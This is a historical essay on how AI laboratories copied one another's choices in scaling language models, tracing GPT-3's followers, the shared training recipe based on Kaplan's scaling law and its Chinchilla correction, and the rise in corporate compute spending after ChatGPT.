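Language models were growing quickly before the paper appeared. OpenAI's first GPT had about 100 million parameters in June 2018, and Google's BERT had about 300 million that October. GPT-2 reached 1.5 billion in February 2019. Nvidia's Megatron had 8 billion that September, and Google's T5 had 11 billion in October. Microsoft's Turing-NLG reached 17 billion in February 2020.

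According to the textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), BERT's success prompted a "gold rush" in which developers built ever larger language models. The book gives no evidence about their motives, but developers did learn from each other's models. Nvidia's researchers based Megatron on GPT-2. OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), then listed Megatron, T5 and Turing-NLG as part of its case for the new model. It noted that each increase in size had brought improvements, so OpenAI was following its competitors' results as well as setting an example for them.

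Google was also spending heavily on compute for language. Its chatbot Meena, announced in January 2020, had fewer parameters than T5 but took about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train, roughly a third as much as GPT-3.

Some researchers thought the gains from size were running out. The LAMBADA test asks a model to supply the last word of a passage, which requires following the whole passage. On this test, Turing-NLG scored only 1.5 percentage points higher than Megatron, despite having twice as many parameters. A group of critics concluded that increasing hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". Brown and colleagues quoted this remark to disagree with it.

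### What GPT-3 added and what it cost

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, or some 3,600 petaflop/s-days, compared with tens for GPT-2. Its design was almost the same as GPT-2's. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions and found that the loss continued to follow a power law over another hundredfold increase in compute, with only a slight deviation at the highest compute.

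Brown and colleagues also showed that the lower loss was useful. Developers had usually adapted a language model to each task by training it further on thousands of examples. GPT-3's users could instead put a few examples, typically 10 to 100, in the prompt, and the model would often continue the pattern without any change to its parameters. This method, called few-shot learning, raised GPT-3's score on LAMBADA to 86.4%, against a previous record of 68%. On TriviaQA, a quiz, GPT-3 answered 71.2% of questions correctly and beat models trained specially for the test that, like GPT-3, could not look anything up.

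GPT-3's gain over Turing-NLG on LAMBADA came partly from its size and partly from the way OpenAI posed the question. A version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters, less than a sixth as many as Turing-NLG, also beat it when given examples to follow. But the examples helped only models that were large enough. They lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points and raised the largest one's by 10. GPT-3 did worse than specialised models on several tests. On a set of questions that people had typed into Google, it scored 29.9%, against 36.6% for a version of T5.

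Compute increased much less than the number of parameters did. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern pointed out in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that GPT-3 had used only about twice as much compute as OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 system. Google and DeepMind had thus already paid for training runs of a similar order of magnitude, but had not used one to train a very large general language model.

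Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a 90% confidence interval of $5 million to $33 million. Cottier estimated $49 million once experiments and failed attempts were included, with an interval of $15 million to $130 million, assuming that the whole project used two to five times as much compute as the final run. Gwern put the training cost at about $5 million. Any of these sums would have been a much larger expense for a university than for Google.

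Many researchers were unimpressed by GPT-3 at first. Gwern recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that they had scoffed at the waste of training such a large model for moderate gains in test scores. Opinion changed over the following months, after OpenAI let outsiders use GPT-3 online and they began posting what it could do. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and data. Several expected much larger models to do even better.

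### Who followed, and how quickly

Cottier studied nine models in detail, including GPT-3, and surveyed others up to September 2022. He used published papers, company announcements and correspondence with people who had built large language models. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it used all its parameters for every token, learned by predicting the next token, and took at least 10^23 FLOP to train. Thirteen models qualified, including GPT-3. The table shows eight of the others, along with PanGu-α, which probably used too little compute to qualify.

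| Model | Developer | Made public | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei and Chinese partners | April 2021 | 207 |
| HyperClova | Naver (South Korea) | May 2021 | 204 |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs (Israel) | August 2021 | 178 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur (China) | October 2021 | 245 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 |
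| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | December 2021 | 260 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 |

DeepMind was a year faster than the table suggests, because it trained Gopher in November and December 2020 and then kept it private for a year. It therefore had a better model than GPT-3 seven months after OpenAI's paper. Training Gopher took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly twice as much as GPT-3. Gopher beat the best previous results on 81% of the tasks for which DeepMind made the comparison.

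Meta took about two years, but it had a different aim, which was to replicate GPT-3 as closely as possible and let approved researchers download the result. Cottier at first counted Meta's model, OPT-175B, as the first successful replication. After readers objected that people who used both models found OPT much worse, he wrote that he would probably no longer classify it that way.

Most of the other developers tried to outdo GPT-3 or build something different, such as a model for another language. Cottier suggests they did so partly because new results attract more attention than replications.

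The sizes they chose are a sign of copying. Six of the nine models in the table have between 175 billion and 260 billion parameters, though nothing in the scaling law favors GPT-3's size of 175 billion. Developers who had discovered scaling independently could just as easily have chosen 60 billion or 600 billion. Similar budgets and chips may explain some of the clustering, but a wish to match or slightly exceed GPT-3 explains it more simply.

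Customer demand explains less. AI21 Labs sold access to its model, but DeepMind kept Gopher to itself and Meta gave OPT away.

### What held the others back

The main obstacle for most organisations was compute. Cottier estimated that it made up 87% of the combined cost of compute and salaries in a typical project, with an interval of 64% to 98%. He was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership that included one.

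EleutherAI, a collective of volunteers, wanted to replicate GPT-3 and make the copy freely available, but it lacked the computing power. CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted to test its equipment, lent it GPUs for free but could not provide enough of them. In February 2022 EleutherAI released a smaller model, with 20 billion parameters. BigScience, a collaboration led by the company Hugging Face, built a model on GPT-3's scale, called BLOOM, after French research agencies contributed about €3 million of computing.

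Training became cheaper for these later followers. Cottier estimated that Meta's final training run for OPT cost $1.7 million, about a seventh of the cost of GPT-3's. Meta used Nvidia's A100 GPU, which could be up to six times more efficient than the V100s OpenAI had used and cost about the same to rent. Nvidia also released free software for training very large models, which the teams behind OPT, Jurassic-1, BLOOM and EleutherAI's model all used. Cheaper hardware and free tools strongly influenced when poorer organisations could follow, but they don't explain why those organisations wanted a model like GPT-3.

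Google and DeepMind had enough chips, data and engineers to build a similar model before GPT-3 appeared, but Cottier concluded that they had not appreciated how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with scale. He based this partly on what they could already afford and partly on what insiders told him. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked with language models, said that Google clearly had the resources to build an equivalent before OpenAI did, but that it was unclear whether it would have been a priority. Cottier estimated that Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM.

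Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on Gopher, told Cottier that DeepMind had started to scale up language models soon after he arrived in October 2019. He wanted them for research on AI safety. He said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". The Gopher paper also credits OpenAI's work as an inspiration. DeepMind therefore did not get the idea of scaling from GPT-3, but GPT-3 helped advocates of scaling there win support.

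DeepMind's earlier start is not good evidence of independent discovery either, because Irving had come there from OpenAI. He may have told DeepMind what OpenAI was trying months before anything was published. Cottier also allows that DeepMind's researchers may have understood the promise of scaling as well as OpenAI's did but been less willing to bet on it.

These two companies are the period's best evidence of information-based imitation. They could already afford a very large language model, and they put more effort into building one after a competitor showed that such a model worked. Irving's remark does not rule out rivalry as another motive.

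The evidence of rivalry is more direct at OpenAI. Cottier estimated that OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper four months later than it could have, partly because it was concerned about the effects of releasing such a powerful model. A senior member of OpenAI told another researcher that the wait had been tense, because it would have been very damaging if someone else had published first. The fear was about credit for the discovery, and there is no sign that it led OpenAI to train a larger model.

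### South Korea and China

Most of the first organisations to announce models as large as GPT-3 were in Asia. One of these models, PanGu-α, came from Huawei, Peking University, the government-sponsored Peng Cheng Laboratory and a start-up called Recurrent AI. GPT-3's best-known number was its parameter count, which PanGu-α exceeded, but PanGu-α used only about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, a sixth as much compute. Cottier was 90% confident that it was clearly less capable than GPT-3. He thought the team might have run out of time or money, or hit a technical problem.

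Naver, a South Korean internet company, announced HyperClova a month later as a model for Korean. The company had brought in new supercomputers in October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, so the order of events fits imitation. How much compute Naver used is less clear. One database lists 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, while Cottier's rough estimate was nearly ten times higher. He thought it only 50% likely that the model was at least as powerful as GPT-3.

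Inspur, a Chinese technology company, reported using 4,095 petaflop/s-days of computation to train Yuan 1.0, about an eighth more than GPT-3 required. Baidu followed with ERNIE 3.0 Titan in December 2021. Baidu's researchers had measured the benefits of scale in 2017, but the company did not announce a model of this size until 19 months after OpenAI had shown what one could do. Its own evidence was evidently not enough to persuade it to build one sooner, although the chips would also have been more expensive then.

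GPT-3 attracted attention in both countries. In the search data that Cottier examined, China had the highest share of searches about it and South Korea the second highest, while the United States came seventeenth. But these developers also had reasons of their own, since OpenAI had trained GPT-3 mainly on English, which left room for models that worked better in Korean or Chinese. The Chinese projects resembled each other partly because Peng Cheng Laboratory, a government-sponsored institution, supported both PanGu-α and ERNIE 3.0 Titan.

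### What would have happened without OpenAI

Within months of GPT-3's publication, people already disagreed about whether OpenAI's example had changed the field's direction. Laboratories that copied OpenAI might have done the same work a little later anyway.

Gwern argued that Google and DeepMind had the hardware, budgets and people to go further than OpenAI, but did not believe that scale was the route to general intelligence. In his account, Google Brain wanted research that would soon be useful in products. DeepMind expected to reproduce the brain's abilities piece by piece, and would pay to scale up each piece only after finding the right algorithm for it. Only OpenAI had bet mainly on simple methods and enormous scale. Gwern quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who held that the only secret of the atomic bomb worth keeping was that one could be built. Wiener wrote that a scientist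 who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it.

Although this was an argument that OpenAI's example should matter a great deal, Gwern thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophy, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". On 26 October 2020, five months after GPT-3's publication, he noted that nobody else had announced a comparable model larger than Turing-NLG.

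Critics replied that companies didn't need a philosophy of scaling to build larger models. Nvidia and Microsoft had trained Megatron and Turing-NLG largely to show off or test their own hardware and software. Larger models worked better, they were becoming cheaper to train, and revenue from products that used them would pay for more. On this view, other companies would have reached GPT-3's scale in smaller steps, at most a few years later. Gwern answered that a few years could decide who got to advanced AI first. He added that cheap hardware alone had never been enough, because many companies could have afforded something like AlexNet years before a graduate student built it.

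Gwern's forecast soon failed because he had underestimated how fast large organisations would change their minds. DeepMind began to train Gopher within weeks of his October check, and by 2022 he was writing that DeepMind and Google Brain were "prioritizing scaling". His diagnosis that disbelief had held the two companies back held up better. A convincing demonstration could remove disbelief quickly, and this is roughly what Cottier's informants described.

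The critics can point out that models were already growing quickly before GPT-3. Between the first GPT and Turing-NLG, the size of the largest model grew 170-fold in 20 months, doubling every 2.7 months. At that pace, somebody would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion parameters in about November 2020, or around May 2021 at the slower pace between Megatron and Turing-NLG. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020, and the first public followers appeared in April and May 2021, so none of them was clearly ahead of the earlier trend. However, OpenAI's own models helped to set that trend, and it might have been slower without them. Other developers had also copied GPT-2, so imitation could partly explain even an unbroken trend.

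Cottier tried to measure the effect directly. He estimated that GPT-3 appeared 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, with an interval of 5 to 17 months. This is a weighted average of three guesses. The first extended the average growth of training compute and gave a date 25 months after GPT-3's actual publication. The second allowed for the fact that leading models often use about ten times more compute than the average, and gave a date only 2 months after it. The third came from a researcher's remark that GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories towards scaling about a year early. He gave the three guesses weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

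0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

Two of the three guesses, 25 months and 2 months, fall outside the 90% interval Cottier calculated from them. The interval is so narrow because the calculation treated the guesses as independent, although two of them used the same data. Cottier acknowledged that the interval should probably be wider.

He also estimated that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months. He based this judgement on how surprising GPT-3 was, how much publicity it received and what three researchers told him. He could not separate the effects of the paper, the publicity and any inside knowledge. He used the same six-month figure for how long another developer would have taken to discover the scaling laws, or to match GPT-3's abilities, if OpenAI had published neither paper. The two estimates therefore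 cannot be used to confirm each other.

Taken at face value, six months is too short to support the claim that Google and DeepMind would have ignored scaling for years, but long enough to suggest that OpenAI's example mattered. At Epoch AI's growth rate of four to five times a year, moving a laboratory six months ahead would roughly double the compute in its largest model at any given date. Cottier's interval runs from one month, which would add a trivial 13% or so, to 18 months, which would multiply compute by eight to eleven, enough to reshape the field.

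This was not yet a compute arms race. Cottier estimates that the organisations that built GPT-3-like models each needed roughly $1 million to $10 million for compute. These sums were too small to have much effect on capital expenditure at Google, Microsoft or Meta. There is also little evidence that OpenAI trained larger models because others were catching up. GPT-3 changed the large laboratories' training choices well before it could have visibly affected their parent companies' spending.

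## 2021 to 2022: a training recipe copied with its error

Several of the laboratories that followed GPT-3 trained their models on far too little text for their size, and on almost exactly the same amount of it. This shared error suggests that they copied a common recipe, just as shared errors in handwritten copies of an old text suggest a common original.

### A rule that favoured size

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to divide it between parameters and tokens. Since training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, a model with twice as many parameters can read only half as much text for the same compute. In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best division was

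*N* ∝ *C*^0.73 and *D* ∝ *C*^0.27,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of tokens and *C* the compute. With a thousand times more compute, a laboratory that followed this rule would train a model about 155 times larger on only 6.5 times as much text. Larger models seemed to learn more from each token, so the cheapest way to reach a given loss was to train a very large model and stop long before it had finished improving. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote.

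They also gave a formula for the number of tokens:

*D* = 4 × 10^10 × *C*^0.26,

with *C* in petaflop/s-days. For GPT-3's budget this comes to between 280 billion and 340 billion tokens, depending on how the developer allows for the size of the batches. OpenAI used 300 billion.

This broke with earlier practice. Brown and colleagues wrote that, because of Kaplan's analysis, they had trained "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". They compared a version of GPT-3 with about 3 billion parameters to RoBERTa-Large, an older model with 355 million. Both took roughly 50 petaflop/s-days to train, which means that RoBERTa-Large had processed about 2 trillion tokens, counting repeats. A laboratory that kept to the habits of 2019 would not have arrived at GPT-3's ratio of parameters to training tokens.

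### The same 300 billion tokens

In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the rule was wrong. They began by comparing the largest models of the time. The last row of the table is Chinchilla, the model they built to test their own rule.

| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
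|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | 300 | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 | 270 | 0.5 |
| LaMDA | Google | 137 | 168 | 1.2 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |

From GPT-3 to Megatron-Turing NLG, the number of parameters triples, but the number of training tokens stays within 10% of 300 billion. LaMDA, a conversational model, falls outside that range, though it also had very little text for its size. Meta's OPT-175B would add little to the comparison because Meta set out to replicate GPT-3.

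A shortage of text doesn't explain why DeepMind trained Gopher on 300 billion tokens. OpenAI had collected about 500 billion tokens, so it might have struggled to find a trillion of the same quality. But *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports that Gopher's 300 billion were only 12.8% of DeepMind's collection. DeepMind also used 300 billion tokens for all the smaller models it trained alongside Gopher, down to one with 44 million parameters, as OpenAI had done with the smaller versions of GPT-3.

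Jurassic-1 is the most revealing case, because its tokens held more text than GPT-3's. AI21 Labs gave the model a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, including whole phrases, while GPT-3 had about 50,000. Lieber, Sharir and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Jurassic-1* that each token held 39% more text on average, so their 300 billion tokens held as much text as about 420 billion of GPT-3's. If AI21 had worked out for itself how much text the model needed, it would have been a coincidence to arrive at the same 300 billion tokens that OpenAI used for GPT-3.

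The researchers wrote that they had followed the settings Brown and colleagues suggested for each model size, and had partly tried to reproduce the make-up of GPT-3's training data. But they used 76 layers instead of GPT-3's 96, because a recent theory implied that a model of this size should have about 80. They had no such reason to change the amount of training, so they kept it the same as GPT-3's.

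The token counts also suggest that later labs copied GPT-3 at least as much as they followed Kaplan's rule. Under the rule, the amount of training text should grow slightly with compute. Scaled up from GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, it would have been about 350 billion for Gopher and 390 billion for Megatron-Turing NLG. DeepMind trained Gopher on 300 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia trained Megatron-Turing NLG on 270 billion.

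### DeepMind tests the rule

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division of compute in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time each, and noted which had the lowest loss for any given amount of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size of the model within each. Models that were too small or too large both did worse, so the loss traced a valley with the best size at the bottom.
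- They fitted a formula for the loss in terms of parameters and tokens to all the results.

The best number of parameters grew as *C*^0.50, *C*^0.49 and *C*^0.46 respectively, compared with Kaplan's *C*^0.73. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate, so a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model about three times larger and train it on about three times as much text.

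The new estimates put the best model size for Gopher's computing budget at 40 billion to 70 billion parameters. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with 70 billion, a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as much text. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. Its smaller size also made it much cheaper to run.

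The comparison was imperfect. DeepMind had also changed the algorithm that adjusts the parameters and slightly changed the tokens. Chinchilla was trained on more text, which was more likely to include some test material, so the researchers put more weight on MMLU than on tests of predicting text. They had only two large training runs to compare. Still, Chinchilla clearly outperformed a model four times its size with the same compute, which should not have happened if Kaplan's rule had been right.

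### What GPT-3 should have looked like

Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became the usual rule of thumb. Putting *D* = 20*N* into *C* = 6*ND* gives *C* = 120*N*². GPT-3's budget was about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, so

*N* = √(3.15 × 10^23 ÷ 120) ≈ 51 billion parameters,

and *D* ≈ 1 trillion tokens. OpenAI had used more than three times as many parameters and less than a third as much text.

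The cost of the mistake can be estimated from a corrected version of DeepMind's loss formula, which Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, published:

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ *N*^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ *D*^0.3658

The first term is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. The second is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having too little text. GPT-3's penalties are 0.059 and 0.132, so most of its avoidable loss came from a lack of text. The 51-billion-parameter model has penalties of 0.091 and 0.084, and its total loss is 1.99, compared with 2.01 for GPT-3.

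Loss falls so slowly with compute that even this small gain means a well-proportioned model could have matched GPT-3 with about 60% of its compute. The waste grew as developers added parameters without adding text. By the same formula, Megatron-Turing NLG also has a loss of 1.99, although it took 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3. Microsoft and Nvidia could have trained an equally good model with little more than a third of the compute. These figures are rough because they extend a formula fitted to much smaller models trained on DeepMind's text.

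The mistake was expensive but hard to notice. Jurassic-1 and GPT-3 had the same average score, 66.7%, on ten tests that AI21 ran without giving examples in the prompt. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) reported record results on several language tests. A laboratory that used OpenAI's recipe got a good model and could not have learned from its results that a smaller one could have been better. This resembles the case in which everyone can see how well the popular option works but nobody has tried the alternative.

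### Why the two studies disagreed

The source of the error matters because a mistake anyone would make is weak evidence of copying. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of examples changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually towards the end of training. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, so a model measured partway through did worse than one whose schedule was planned to end there.

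Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found that the learning-rate schedule was not the main cause of the discrepancy. They reproduced Kaplan's method and then corrected one thing at a time. Before any corrections, the best number of parameters on one of their two datasets grew as *C*^0.84, close to the *C*^0.88 that Kaplan's team had found before adjusting for batch size. Kaplan's team had left out the compute used by the model's last layer, which is a small share of the total in a large model but most of it in a very small one. Counting it lowered the exponent to 0.71. Kaplan's team had also raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of training, which held back small models. Correcting that lowered the exponent to 0.60. Lowering the learning rate on a separate schedule for each run, which Hoffmann and colleagues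 had thought essential, only reduced it to 0.57. When Porian's team instead chose suitable settings for each model size, they got 0.50, which agrees with DeepMind's result.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. Kaplan's team had not counted embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. Pearce and Song took DeepMind's formula, left out the same parameters and looked only at models as small as Kaplan's. This gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78, although the original formula implied about 0.5.

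Another laboratory could have made some of these mistakes independently. Several later studies also left out embedding parameters, for example. But a laboratory working independently would have been much less likely to make all of them, get the same bias and then settle on 300 billion tokens.

One of the three methods in DeepMind's paper also contained an error. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from the colours and positions of dots in one of the paper's charts, and found that the fitted formula did not match them. The formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model on Chinchilla's scale, but DeepMind had used 20, which its other two methods supported. The stated uncertainty was also so small that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early, and the corrected formula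 gives about 20. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that DeepMind's parameter counts differed by up to 15.2% from those implied by its descriptions of the models, but that this barely changed the ratio.

### Sound learning or herding?

The shared error makes it very unlikely that these laboratories discovered the recipe independently. Hoffmann and colleagues also wrote that many recent large models had used about 300 billion tokens "following" Kaplan's paper and GPT-3's training setup. Several of these researchers had worked on Gopher, so they knew firsthand how at least one of those models was developed.

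This shows where the settings came from, but it doesn't explain why the laboratories spent as much as they did, because Kaplan's rule is only a way to divide a budget of a given size.

Using the rule was also reasonable. It came from a careful study by the people who had built the best language model of the time, and the followers had no results of their own that contradicted it. AI21's choice of 76 layers suggests that it used its own evidence, which a herding firm would have neglected. The followers were learning from a better-informed competitor about how to allocate compute.

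But the laboratories could have looked for more evidence. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that their formulas would break down by about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, roughly what Megatron-Turing NLG took. The largest budget in DeepMind's nine-budget experiment was about half a percent of what Gopher had used. Hundreds of such runs are expensive, but a company about to train Gopher could have afforded a smaller version of the test first. DeepMind published its correction about 15 months after it trained Gopher. Unlike the firms in the cascade example, these laboratories had to pay for their own evidence, and they had less reason to do so because a respected competitor had already published an answer.

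### How the correction spread

No one publicly corrected Kaplan's rule for 26 months. Developers then seem to have changed course fairly quickly. Pearce and Song credit DeepMind's paper with starting a trend towards smaller models trained on more text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a replication from 2023 and one from 2024 that found the best ratio also depends on the quality of the text. AI21 reported in Stanford CRFM's transparency report *AI21 Labs* (2024) that it had built Jurassic-2 from a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, four times the amount it had used to train Jurassic-1. Google's PaLM appeared days after the correction, too soon for its designers to have learned from it.

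The change of course fits information-based imitation better than a contest over size for its own sake. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) acknowledged in *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* that the field, including DeepMind, had focused on increasing the number of parameters. If laboratories had mainly wanted to announce a higher parameter count than their rivals, evidence that smaller models worked better would have given them little reason to change course.

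Cost gave them another reason to change. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Many developers have since deliberately gone far above that ratio, because a small model trained on a great deal of text is cheap to run each time a customer uses it. They adapted DeepMind's finding to their own businesses rather than copying it without thinking.

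Compute remained at least as attractive after the correction. DeepMind estimated that properly training a model of GPT-3's size would take 3.7 trillion tokens and 3.85 × 10^24 FLOP, about twelve times the compute OpenAI had used. Developers could now train a better model with the same compute, and had a clearer idea of how to use much more of it.

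## 2022 to 2024: ChatGPT and the rise in corporate spending

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free trial, and five days later Altman announced that a million people had signed up. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January. GPT-3 had impressed researchers and software developers for two years but had reached far fewer people. ChatGPT's growth showed large companies that language models had a mass market.

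ChatGPT was much weaker evidence for scaling. In Epoch AI's table of notable models, GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, took about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That was eight times as much as GPT-3 but almost the same as PaLM, which Google had announced in April 2022. Google also had a chatbot, LaMDA, which only limited groups of users could try. ChatGPT's advantages were a simple chat page and the way OpenAI had finished the training. People rated sample answers, and OpenAI adjusted the model to give more answers like the ones they preferred. When OpenAI first did this to GPT-3, in early 2022, the extra training took less than 2% as much compute as the original run.

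ChatGPT is therefore a difficult case for the imitation hypothesis, because it gave companies customers to serve as well as a rival to fear.

### Google and Microsoft

Google reacted within three weeks of ChatGPT's release. On 21 December 2022, Nico Grant and Cade Metz reported in *The New York Times* that its managers had declared a "code red". A chatbot that answered questions directly might draw people away from Google's search pages, where advertising brought in more than half of the company's revenue. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, moved several teams onto AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Microsoft put an OpenAI model into Bing the next day, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *The Verge* he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", referring to Google.

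In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. Pichai said that a single team backed by Google's computing resources would make faster progress. Until then, Google's own researchers had built PaLM, and DeepMind had separately built Gopher and Chinchilla. The merger let Google use more of its existing chips to train one model. That model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, came out that December and took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, 20 times as much as PaLM.

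Google already knew before ChatGPT that large models worked. It learned from ChatGPT how many people would use one, but the danger to its search business explains its alarm better than a change of mind about scaling does.

The timing of Microsoft's investment fits the hypothesis less well. On 23 January 2023 Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI, which news reports put at $10 billion, ten times what it had promised in 2019. But *The Wall Street Journal* had reported in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, that the companies were in advanced talks about more funding. ChatGPT's success therefore can't have started the negotiations, though it may have raised the price or sped up the signing.

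ChatGPT cannot have influenced the size of GPT-4 either, because OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out, although it did not release the model until March 2023. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the final training run cost $40 million, which covers electricity and the value that the hardware lost during the run. Buying the hardware outright would have cost about $800 million, or about 3% of Microsoft's capital expenditure in the year to June 2022. Before ChatGPT, a very large company could pay for the world's largest training run without much effect on its accounts.

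### Anthropic's investors and xAI

Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Google paid about $300 million for roughly a tenth of the company, according to press reports from February 2023, and promised up to $2 billion more that October. Amazon announced in September 2023 that it would invest up to $4 billion, and doubled its commitment in November 2024. These sums were large compared with Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates at $433 million in 2023. Amodei expected costs to rise quickly, and Cottier and colleagues quote his forecast that leading developers would spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run in 2024.

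Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic resembled Microsoft's with OpenAI. In each, a cloud company invested in a laboratory that spent much of its money on the company's computers. Amazon and Google could have copied Microsoft, but any cloud company might have thought of the arrangement independently, since it secured a large customer and gave other customers access to a popular model. Anthropic also agreed to train models on Amazon's chips, which helped Amazon compete with Nvidia as well as Microsoft.

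Elon Musk's motives are easier to identify. He registered an AI company, xAI, in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4. He introduced the company publicly in July. xAI rented GPUs at first, but in 2024 it built its own cluster, Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, and started it that summer with 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading GPU at the time. Musk wrote in July 2024 that xAI had to build faster than any other AI company because this was "the only way to catch up."

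By March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips, hardware worth about $7 billion and a power demand of 300 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's models took 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP for Grok-1, from November 2023, and 3.5 × 10^26 for Grok 3, from February 2025, a 120-fold increase in 15 months. At the usual growth rate for the largest models, the increase would have been about eightfold. If rivalry speeds up spending, a late entrant should speed up most, as xAI did. However, a well-funded new company would probably grow faster than the rest of the field whatever its reasons.

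### Meta buys GPUs to catch TikTok

Meta also seems to have rushed to follow OpenAI. In *Meta's Bizarre AI Infrastructure Choice Costs Them $100s of Millions* (May 2023), Patel and Wong expected Meta to buy more H100s that year than any other company, including Microsoft.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a different explanation in an April 2024 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Mark Zuckerberg*. Meta had been trying to make Reels, its short-video service, as good as TikTok. Facebook and Instagram had mostly ranked posts from people and pages a user already followed, perhaps a few thousand at a time. To compete with TikTok, they had to choose from hundreds of millions of posts by strangers, and Meta didn't have enough GPUs to train the necessary models as quickly as it wanted. Zuckerberg decided never to be short of GPUs again, so he ordered enough for Reels and the other feeds,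 then doubled the order in case Meta needed them for something else. He guessed that this would involve training large models, probably to recommend content.

Meta's accounts support his chronology. Its capital expenditure rose by 68% in 2022, almost all of it before ChatGPT. On 26 October 2022 Meta told investors that substantially all of the growth in its planned capital expenditure for 2023 would go on AI capacity. In February 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, it cut that plan from $34–37 billion to $30–33 billion because it had found a cheaper design for its data centres. Meta would probably not have cut its plan if fear of ChatGPT had been driving it to build more.

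But the order was still partly imitation. TikTok had shown that people would watch videos from strangers if the recommendations were good enough, and it was taking viewers from Meta. Meta therefore had both evidence that the approach worked and a competitive reason to copy it, but it was copying a video service, not a large language model. Meta placed the other half of the order in case it had needs it could not yet foresee.

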